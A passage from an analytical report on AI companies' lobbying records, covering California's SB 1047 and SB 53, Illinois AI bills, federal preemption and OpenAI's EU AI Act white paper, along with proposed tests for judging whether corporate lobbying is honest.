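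In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It mainly proposed relying on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a poor plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

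Legislators amended the bill on August 15. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describe the main changes. Anthropic listed the requests that legislators had not granted.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | The bill after August 15 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, though another state agency took over some of its functions |
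| Before any harm occurs, punish only missing plans, dishonesty and imminent dangers | Partly done; the attorney general could still ask a court for an order |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | Done |
| Remove criminal penalties | Done |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not done; the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not done |
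| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | Not done |

On August 21, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose the new text of the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom the same day that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version it had wanted, and that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it did not ask him to sign. Five days later, Elon Musk posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill because of the risk to the public (Fortune, 2024). Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* that the Assembly had passed the bill 49 to 15. Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

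Observers drew opposite conclusions from these positions. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition and its approach to safety. In Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. A defender could reply that OpenAI objected to who was regulating, so one would not expect it to criticise individual provisions.

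Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the changes Anthropic recommended had loosened developers' legal liability, and that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after a catastrophe. Anthropic complained that the same text still let the attorney general seek such orders before any harm. Someone who wanted the June bill would fault Anthropic for the amendments, while someone who compared the August bill with having no law would give the company credit.

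Critics of Google and Meta thought the companies were trying to escape responsibility. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech". Meta's defenders could point out that it releases models for anyone to download and modify, which makes it hard for the company to control how people use them.

### Reasons to fear AI and still oppose the bill

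A company could stand by its warnings and still oppose SB 1047 by rejecting the third premise of the say-do accusation, that anyone with those fears should support the bill. Opponents disputed whether the bill would reduce the danger, whether a state should act, whether a better bill was possible, and whether this one's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Some also disputed the danger itself. NetChoice (2024) told Newsom that mass-casualty attacks using these models were "theoretical" and had no real-world examples. A company that has warned the public about such attacks can't consistently make this argument, and if its trade association does, the company should say it disagrees.

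Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), argued that the bill would probably make people less safe. They expected it to restrict safety tools and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and to send users to less safe foreign models. The claim about foreign models is a prediction about what American developers and their customers would do, and a company that makes it should offer evidence.

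Meta's objection about testing was better founded. Anthropic similarly said that best practices in AI safety were still being researched, and warned that state agencies might be wrong about what worked. Anthropic still concluded that the law should require companies to publish a plan and should attach consequences to a bad one. Immature science is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it does not by itself show that legislators should have done nothing.

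OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government, not the states, should deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It wrote that federal agencies had the expertise and that states would compete with them for scarce staff. It said states should keep to narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. California's legislature couldn't have met this objection with any amendment, so OpenAI's failure to criticise particular clauses isn't evidence of bad faith.

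The veto did not vindicate the argument, though. Newsom (2024) rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He objected to this bill's design, including its strict standards for large models even when people used them for basic tasks. Anthropic had said that federal law might be best in theory but that it expected Congress not to act in time, and Wiener told startup founders the same. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a frontier AI safety law, as both had predicted.

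Newsom promised to work on another bill, and he signed SB 53 a year later. Whether that was a better bill depends on the benchmark. SB 53 costs developers less and leaves them to design their own safety plans, but it doesn't require an audit. When Anthropic endorsed it, the company praised its disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. But in August 2024, Anthropic had warned that disclosure alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It called harder incentives essential and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes as one.

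SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own plan, but does not make the developer liable if a poor plan leads to a catastrophe. Anthropic can fairly say that a partial law is better than none, but supporters of SB 1047 could have said the same to companies that held out for something better.

The warnings about cost were the most dramatic. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", and OpenAI predicted that engineers would leave the state. But the $100 million threshold would have exempted almost all startups from the direct duties. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, told Newsom that the burden was probably feasible for companies like itself. This is good evidence against large developers' claims that the bill was unworkable, but it doesn't answer Meta's objection, because Anthropic keeps control of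 its models and so would not have faced the same liability for other people's modifications. Wiener also recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had predicted an exodus of companies that never happened.

### What the amendments showed about the objections

All four defences are reasonable in principle, but a company could use any of them as a pretext. To test them, a critic can ask whether the company named an alternative, whether it worked for it, and what it did when legislators changed the part it had complained about. The critic can answer these questions without deciding whether SB 1047 was a good bill.

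Anthropic does best on these questions. It named specific amendments, sent them to the committee that could make them, and changed its position when legislators adopted many of them. It had promised support only if legislators made all the changes, so its cautious letter in August did not break a promise. However, Anthropic had helped write the version it then called an improvement, which weakens its case. A critic who thinks enforcement before harm occurs was the most valuable part of the bill can accept that Anthropic was consistent and still say that it made the bill worse.

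The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce does much worse. The Chamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), from the week after the amendments, told Assembly members that no amount of fine-tuning could fix the bill. It recommended a national approach and pointed to the voluntary commitments many coalition members had made at the White House.

In its veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". But legislators had already replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary legal standard for judging fault. The coalition's complaints about customer checks and shutdown requirements still applied. When an opponent repeats an objection that legislators have largely met, critics have good reason to think that the objection was not its motive.

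Other opponents acknowledged the changes. A group of California's Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom with serious concerns on the day of the amendments. Four days later, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a follow-up that credited legislators with adding flexibility and clarity but found substantial problems with the bill's underlying construct. A sincere opponent might respond this way, although the response doesn't show that the remaining objections were sound.

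OpenAI's record is mixed. It named three federal bills that it supported. By its own description, one would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third would have paid for AI education. None of them would have required a frontier developer to test a model or publish a safety plan, so they were not a substitute for the bill OpenAI opposed.

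Critics should also be careful about which objections they attribute to a company. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2025 that OpenAI had objected to SB 1047's outside evaluations and incident reporting, but OpenAI's letter to Wiener criticises neither. OpenAI has since proposed audits and incident reporting itself. Someone relying on the institute's summary would call that a reversal on both measures, but the letter shows only that OpenAI didn't want California to impose them.

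The useful documents for Google and Meta are any letters they sent after August 15. AI Lab Watch lists Google's registered position as "oppose unless amended", which implies that some set of amendments would have ended its opposition. A critic could compare Google's requests with the August text and see how many of them legislators had granted.

### When support looks as suspicious as opposition

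Without an agreed benchmark, observers can also interpret a company's support for a law in opposite ways. When Musk backed SB 1047, Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) suggested that his motives might be more complicated than a wish for regulation. He had earlier called for a six-month pause in AI development while his own projects continued, often with fewer safeguards than his rivals'.

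Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 drew a more serious charge, although reviewers for the Future of Life Institute counted such positions in its favour because they matched its warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Dario Amodei replied the following week that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, that Anthropic had supported this exemption, and that startups were among its most important customers.

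The reply answers most of the charge about startups. The exemption is partial, since any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical incidents. But few startups can afford that much computing, so SB 53 would have been a poor way for Anthropic to burden small competitors.

A more cautious version of the charge, that Anthropic stood to gain from the law, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic had already published a safety framework, so the law required little change from it and may have required more from large rivals that were less careful. Anthropic also markets itself as the safe choice, and a law that treats its practices as the standard supports that claim. These benefits give it a motive to back the law, but they don't show that it disbelieves its own warnings or that the law is bad for the public.

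Critics can accuse a developer worried about AI safety of hypocrisy if it opposes a safety law (the say-do accusation) and of capture if it supports one (Sacks's charge). Accusations that a company can avoid only by staying silent are a poor test of its conduct. Evidence of capture would have to be more specific, such as a clause that Anthropic requested and that burdens its competitors while doing little for safety. Most of the requests in Anthropic's July 2024 letter would instead have reduced duties for every developer.

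### One national standard or none

Companies that support federal preemption usually defend it as a way to replace many state laws with one good rule. In its 2025 record, the Future of Life Institute listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as supporters and Anthropic as an opponent. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committees funded by AI investors and executives also want preemption. They argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American developers and help China.

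All four companies say they would like national rules, so the preference alone doesn't separate them. They disagree about what should happen to state laws until Congress acts, which depends partly on how likely Congress is to act at all. Suppose that state laws remove 2 percent of the risk from frontier AI, and that a good federal law would remove 5 percent. If Congress blocks the states now and passes the federal law later with probability *r*, the expected reduction is *r* × 5 percent. That exceeds 2 percent only when

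*r* > 2/5, or 40 percent

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the savings from uniform rules and the harm done while waiting for a federal law. But it shows how two people who both want a strong federal law can sincerely disagree about a moratorium, with the one more optimistic about Congress supporting it. If the federal law would only copy the state duties, however, blocking the states first can't make anyone safer, whatever the odds that Congress acts. And if one statute sets the national duties and overrides the states at the same time, the outcome doesn't depend on Congress acting later.

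The record since 2024 supports the pessimists. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) quotes Illinois Governor JB Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should pass a similar law, but that many of them are "captive to special interests". The similarity of the three state laws also weakens the complaint about 50 different regimes. A company could ask Congress to resolve the laws' differences over deadlines and audits without asking it to remove their other provisions.

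A critic can judge a company's support for preemption by what it wants in place of the state laws, and when. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026, which would write the main state laws into national law, is good evidence against the charge that the company wants no rules. Its August 2025 letter to Newsom was much weaker evidence, because OpenAI would have accepted an agreement with a federal agency without specifying the terms.

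### OpenAI's two Illinois bills

In April 2026 OpenAI was supporting an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for some major disasters caused by their models. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), if a model caused death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, the developer would not be liable unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. This protection extended to cases in which a model helped somebody create a biological or nuclear weapon. The developer would also need a public safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing that requirement.

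OpenAI said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Two law professors disagreed. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company does something highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in exchange for a very weak duty.

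Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with protections for children. This fits its 2024 letters, in which it treated liability after a catastrophe as a way to make developers take their safety plans seriously. OpenAI, which supported SB 3444, is a rival, so opposing the bill may also have suited Anthropic commercially.

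By early June OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, the bill that requires yearly outside audits. The legislature passed it in May and Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were probably referring to OpenAI's switch from SB 3444 to SB 315 when they wrote that the company had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month.

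The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a company could want both compulsory audits and protection from lawsuits. It could also have changed its mind after criticism, or moved to the bill that was going to pass. Experts had told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to become law. The date of the endorsement would help to decide between these explanations, because backing a bill before a close vote is stronger evidence of support than welcoming it afterwards. A letter withdrawing support for SB 3444 would also help.

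OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is harder to reconcile with its position on SB 1047. In 2024 it told Wiener that biological and nuclear risks belonged to the federal government. In 2026 it supported a state law on who should pay when AI contributes to those same kinds of disaster. OpenAI explained that it works with states when there is no federal legislation, but there was none in 2024 either. If its view of the states' role had changed, it should say why. Otherwise a critic can reasonably suspect that its objection to state action depended on whether the state was adding or removing duties.

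### The same lobbying scored four ways

An invented company shows how much the choice of standard can matter. It warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and takes three positions:

- It supports a state law requiring developers to publish safety plans and assess and reduce risks, much like SB 53.
- It opposes a bill that would make developers pay for catastrophes even if they had taken reasonable care.
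- It supports a national law that would override state laws, keep the four duties common to the frontier frameworks and drop Illinois's compulsory audit.

The company has also published statements saying that it wants national transparency rules and that developers should answer in court for any catastrophe they cause.

The scores below use InfluenceMap's scale from −2 to +2 and a simplified conversion, 50 + 25 × the average. The average excludes any position that the standard doesn't address. The last column replaces the national law with a bare moratorium, which would block state laws and put nothing in their place.

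| Standard | Transparency law | Liability bill | National law | Overall figure | Figure with a bare moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal floor | +2 | Not covered | +2 | 100 | 50 |
| Expert survey | +1 | Not covered | −1 | 50 | 38 |
| Own-words test | +2 | −2 | +2 | 67 | 33 |
| Stronger is better | +2 | −2 | −2 | 33 | 33 |

The company gets a perfect score on the national law when judged by the legal floor, which covers only the four duties it supports in both places. The surveyed experts strongly favoured outside audits, so by their standard the company gets partial credit for a transparency law without one and loses a point for removing the audit in Illinois. But the experts were asked about safety practices, so their answers don't show who should pay after a disaster. If stronger is always better, the company fails on the national law, and any company loses points for preferring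 the weaker of two rules, even when the stronger one is badly designed.

The own-words figure depends on a single sentence. If the company had written that *negligent* developers should answer in court, its opposition to liability without fault would be consistent with its own words, and its figure would rise from 67 to 100. The figure would also be 100 if the company had never mentioned the courts, so the company again scores lower for being candid.

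The bare moratorium scores −2 under every standard because it keeps none of the common duties, removes practices that experts recommend, contradicts the company's request for national rules, and is weaker than the laws it would block. The legal floor still produces a figure of 50, but only because that figure averages the moratorium with the transparency law, so the scores for each position are a better guide. A critic can therefore attack this company for supporting the moratorium without first choosing a benchmark, but must choose one to attack it for opposing the liability bill.

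### Which accusations the disagreement defeats

Because informed people disagree about which AI policies are good, a company that fears catastrophe and opposed SB 1047 is not necessarily insincere. Some who shared that fear also opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it while agreeing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. For the same reason, supporting preemption does not prove that a company wants no rules, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not prove that it was attempting regulatory capture. In each case, the critic assumes that the company accepts a disputed view of the policy.

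A disputed benchmark makes it harder, but not impossible, to prove that a company's objection was a pretext. The bill's text won't settle the question, but a series of dated documents might. A company that keeps raising new objections as legislators meet the old ones, or that always prefers a federal law but never asks for one that imposes duties, becomes less believable each time. A single bill can't establish such a pattern, so critics should expect to follow a company through several.

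Some accusations hardly depend on a policy benchmark. If a company asks for national safety rules and then lobbies for a moratorium that includes none, critics can judge it against its own proposal. The same goes for a company that tells one state to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and asks another to limit its liability for them. The company may have a good explanation, but critics can ask for it without first proving that either bill was wise.

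## Tests of honest lobbying that need no agreed policy

A company that misrepresents a bill to legislators has done something wrong, even if the bill is bad. Under the conduct test, a scorer therefore asks whether a company's lobbying is open, truthful and the same in public and private, whatever policy the company favours. People who disagree about SB 1047 can still agree on the answers.

### Four questions and the evidence each one needs

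| Question about the company | What would prove a breach | What falls short of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does it tell officials what it tells the public? | A private letter or official minutes that contradict what it was saying in public about the same proposal at the time | A private request that is only more detailed than the public statement |
| Does it describe bills accurately? | A factual claim that conflicts with the bill's text on that date | A gloomy forecast of the bill's effects |
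| Does it disclose what it asks for, and through whom? | A request, or funding for a group that lobbied, that outsiders learned of only from a leak or a records request | A trade secret cut from a letter it published |
| Does it keep specific promises? | A promise with a date or a condition, and a record of the company missing it | A failure to live up to a general aim |

Companies can stress different subjects to different audiences without breaching the test, but they would breach it by telling the public that the risk is grave and a senator that it is trivial. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, complained that OpenAI had made a lot of noise in Washington about a tax credit for training data centre ventilation engineers, while companies talked in podcasts about massive risks. He wanted the two narratives "a little closer together".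 That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but wanting more engineers doesn't contradict a warning about catastrophe.

A false statement about a bill may be an honest mistake, because the text can change quickly. It looks worse if the lobbyist repeats it after the text has changed, as the California Chamber of Commerce did when it complained of "guarantees" that legislators had already taken out of SB 1047. Slogans are harder to check because nobody can compare them with a clause of a bill. One example is "regulation stifles innovation", a dominant argument in the news stories that the University of Edinburgh researchers analysed.

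Promises are easiest to check when they are specific. Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks but had not done so, which anyone can confirm by looking for the documents.

### What OpenAI asked for in the EU AI Act

OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels shows how the test works on a real accusation. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act banned some uses of AI, set strict rules for uses it classed as high-risk, and placed few duties on most others. People can use a model such as GPT-3 for almost anything, so it did not fit neatly into any class, and legislators argued for more than two years over how to classify such models.

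In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman toured world capitals and repeatedly called for global AI regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME on June 20, reported that OpenAI had also lobbied behind the scenes to weaken significant parts of the E.U.'s AI Act. Perrigo had obtained documents about the lobbying from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

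Altman had been open about his doubts about the Act, though. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023), he said in May that the current draft "would be overregulating", but that he had heard it was "going to get pulled back". He said OpenAI would try to comply and would cease operating in Europe if it couldn't. He also told an audience in Munich that regulators should typically wait and see, but that AI was an area "where we should be proactive". Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

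The most important document was a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to European officials in September 2022. In it the company applauded the EU for attempting a comprehensive law and made four main requests:

1. *General-purpose systems.* One draft exempted providers who ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, but withdrew the exemption from any provider with sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this would encourage providers to "turn a blind eye". It proposed keeping the exemption for those who also checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
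2. *Text that passes for human writing.* A European Parliament committee report would have made systems high-risk if they generated text that falsely appeared human and authentic. OpenAI wanted to drop this and rely on the Act's transparency rules.
3. *Schools and jobs.* OpenAI accepted that AI used to make hiring decisions should be high-risk. It wanted to exclude uses such as drafting a job description or an exam question for a person to edit.
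4. *Safety updates.* Developers should be able to make a system safer without repeating its official assessment, but would have to reverse the update if it proved harmful.

The first three requests were about which systems count as high-risk. The table compares them with the adopted Act, using artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* and *Article 55*, the European Commission's *Article 6* and *Article 53*, and an account of the transparency rules by the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

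| OpenAI's request | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class if providers guard against misuse | The high-risk list has no entry for general-purpose systems as such. Their providers have separate duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce risks and report serious incidents |
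| Drop the entry on human-seeming text and rely on transparency | The list has no such entry. Providers must let people know they are dealing with AI and mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it |
| Limit the entries on education and employment to uses with a material effect | Both entries remain, with an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing decisions. Systems that profile people cannot use it |

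OpenAI got much of what it wanted on classification. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk, but not one that only flags discriminatory wording in a job advert, which is close to the distinction OpenAI drew. But the employment entry still covers targeted job advertising, which OpenAI's proposed wording left out. The timing has also favoured OpenAI's preferred approach. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* reports that the transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, while legislators have postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 and some to August 2028.

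None of this proves that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. In the same month as the white paper, the software trade group BSA and other associations urged policymakers in *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022) to exclude general-purpose AI from the Act's scope. These groups asked for more than OpenAI did, but they published their request.

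### Which criticism of OpenAI stands

OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI, that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. A spokesperson added that the company had supported the later decision to treat foundation models, the large models that developers build other products on, as a separate category.

The point about timing is fair, because OpenAI's opinion of rules for GPT-3 is weak evidence of what it wanted for the stronger models that Altman discussed in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, two months after the white paper. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators.

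The charge that OpenAI watered down the law depends on a view of what the law should have been. Someone who thought it a mistake to class every text generator as high-risk would call the same amendment an improvement. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo that OpenAI had used talk of public benefit to mask its financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, said OpenAI boasted about its safety practices but refused to let legislators make them a minimum requirement. Leufer is only partly right. OpenAI did propose making checks for misuse a legal condition of the exemption, though these would have been much lighter than the duties for high-risk systems.

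The documents don't prove a contradiction either. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most powerful systems, and OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. A person could believe both, and a company can support a law's aims in public while asking officials to fix clauses it considers faulty.

A company should still publish the fixes it asks for, and the criticism of OpenAI is justified on this point. For nine months the public could hear that OpenAI favoured regulation but could not read which clauses it wanted legislators to delete. When Altman said he had "heard" the draft would be pulled back, his listeners could not have known that his company had asked for narrower rules in an earlier draft. OpenAI wrote its paper at officials' request, but that does not explain why it kept the paper private. The criticism would be fair even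 if all four requests had improved the Act.

A possible breach of accuracy is harder to establish. In March 2023, OpenAI told Commission officials that people could instruct an AI to refuse to explain, for example, how to create dangerous substances. Perrigo points out that researchers had shown how to get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts. If OpenAI didn't mention this, it made the safeguard sound more reliable than it was. But the evidence is an official's summary of the meeting, which may have left out some of what OpenAI said.

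OpenAI has since been more open. It announced its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom in a public post, although the letter's request, too, would have reduced the company's duties. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) set out how the company was preparing for the European law. On disclosure, the letter to Newsom was better conduct, whatever one thinks of its request.

### Other companies' papers in Brussels

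Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) makes a broader charge, that technology companies called for regulation in public while privately resisting "any form of regulation of foundation models". The group campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, and its own evidence is more mixed than this charge suggests. Its *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to EU governments, which the group obtained from Sweden through freedom of information requests. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when people used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's approach as "more targeted", but asked for references to independent experts to be removed. Both companies were asking for narrower rules rather than no rules, though Microsoft's change would have removed an outside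 check.

Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own suggested wording beside the drafts of the three EU institutions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025 Meta described the draft EU Code of Practice as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Meta later publicly declined to sign the Code. On that evidence, Meta was consistent but not open, and a scorer should record the two findings separately.

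### Two general standards that an AI scorer could adapt

Scorers can draw these tests from existing frameworks. *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020), which the consultancy Carnstone wrote for the Meridian Institute, has five principles: legitimacy, transparency, consistency, accountability and opportunity. The Good Lobby's *TGL Scorecard Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2024) traces it to civil society groups that wanted to hold their corporate partners to account during a dialogue. The terms of that dialogue remain confidential. Carnstone applies the same rules to companies and campaigners because it thinks good lobbying depends on the process, not the cause.

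The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying and Influence* (2024) revises a 2010 text and mainly addresses governments, though it encourages companies to follow it too.

| Subject | Responsible Lobbying Framework | OECD recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Companies stay consistent with their values, professional codes and other public positions | Governments ensure that lobbying fits companies' commitments on responsible business conduct |
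| Accuracy | Companies are "open, complete and truthful" and respect peer-reviewed science | Names deceptive or misleading evidence as a source of undue influence |
| Direct lobbying | Companies disclose who lobbied which officials, on what issues, how often, the outcomes sought, the positions taken, the money spent and the materials shared | Governments publish who lobbied whom, on whose behalf, about what, with what objectives, and the supporting documents |
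| Lobbying through others | Companies list their memberships and board seats, and act when an association's position differs from theirs, if necessary by withdrawing support | Governments make companies disclose memberships and any funding of others to lobby, and ensure openness about work through trade associations, think tanks and advertising |

Under Carnstone's standard, companies publish disclosures at least once a year and may withhold commercially sensitive material. Their boards oversee lobbying positions, and periodic audits check that the disclosures are complete. The standard would have made OpenAI's white paper public by late 2023. The OECD adds an independent body that can investigate and impose penalties, and a "footprint" for each decision, which is a public record of who tried to influence it and what they submitted. Only governments can supply these two additions.

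Part of the framework needs care when adapted to AI, because it depends on the missing policy benchmark. Under the legitimacy principle, lobbyists must not undermine existing public policy frameworks, and Carnstone suggests that users define the key ones for their own sector. For AI, that would restart the argument over whether the White House or California sets the standard. Climate groups already had a benchmark in the Paris goals. *Responsible lobbying principles*, from a project on climate lobbying, has a consistency principle that requires companies to align their public and private messages and says their lobbying should fit those goals. Ramani reports in *Blueprint for Responsible Policy Engagement on Climate Change* that investors who wanted openness about trade associations also asked for lobbying in line with Paris. A scorer of AI companies can apply the rules on openness and consistency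 now, without setting a policy goal.

### What lobbying registers leave out

In the United States, federal lobbying reports name the client, the lobbyists, the money, the issues and often the bills, but they don't have to state whether the client supported or opposed a bill. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* added up the reports for July to September 2026 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million.

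The spending figures include Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, and POGO itself notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. The figures therefore don't support a campaigner's claim to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The California legislature's bill analyses are more useful to a scorer than a dollar figure because they record positions such as "oppose unless amended".

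EU records have a similar gap. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October 2023, two-thirds of them with companies and trade associations, including seven with OpenAI. Corporate Europe Observatory found little information on what the lobbyists said. Outsiders can request the Commission's records of its meetings, but not those of individual MEPs. One MEP, Kim van Sparrentak, volunteered that OpenAI had told her it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and had also called for "flexibility".

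Transparency International EU advises companies to include more than the basic information in their EU Transparency Register entries. Few governments require that much disclosure. *Regulating lobbying activities to protect competition* (2026), an OECD paper, finds that lobbying transparency rules lag behind best practice in many countries.

### Honest lobbying for an unsafe policy

A developer could publish every letter, describe each bill correctly, tell officials exactly what it tells the public, and still persuade a legislature to abandon safety testing. It would pass the conduct test, even though abandoning the testing might put people in more danger. BSA was open about wanting general-purpose AI excluded from the European law, but that openness has no bearing on whether the exclusion was a good idea.

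Disclosure also doesn't give everyone an equal voice. Few advocacy groups could have produced Meta's 134-page table. Under Carnstone's framework, companies should not spend so much that they crowd out other interests, but the framework includes no figure, so a scorer would have to decide how much is too much. A company can also disclose its donations to super PACs in full and still use them to outspend everyone else.

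The conduct test penalises candour less than the own-words test does, because a company that keeps its requests private fails the disclosure question once a request comes to light. Until then, the company may still look better than a rival that publishes everything.

Publicly stated positions would also give scorers the evidence to apply any policy benchmark that governments or scientists agree on later. InfluenceMap can score a company against the IPCC's findings only because it has the company's statements. If governments adopted a limit on AI risk in 2030, a scorer would want to know which developers had asked for weaker audits in 2026, in what words and before which vote. The scorer could find this in published letters, but private requests would survive only in the files of officials who had kept them, as OpenAI's white paper did until a journalist asked the Commission for it.
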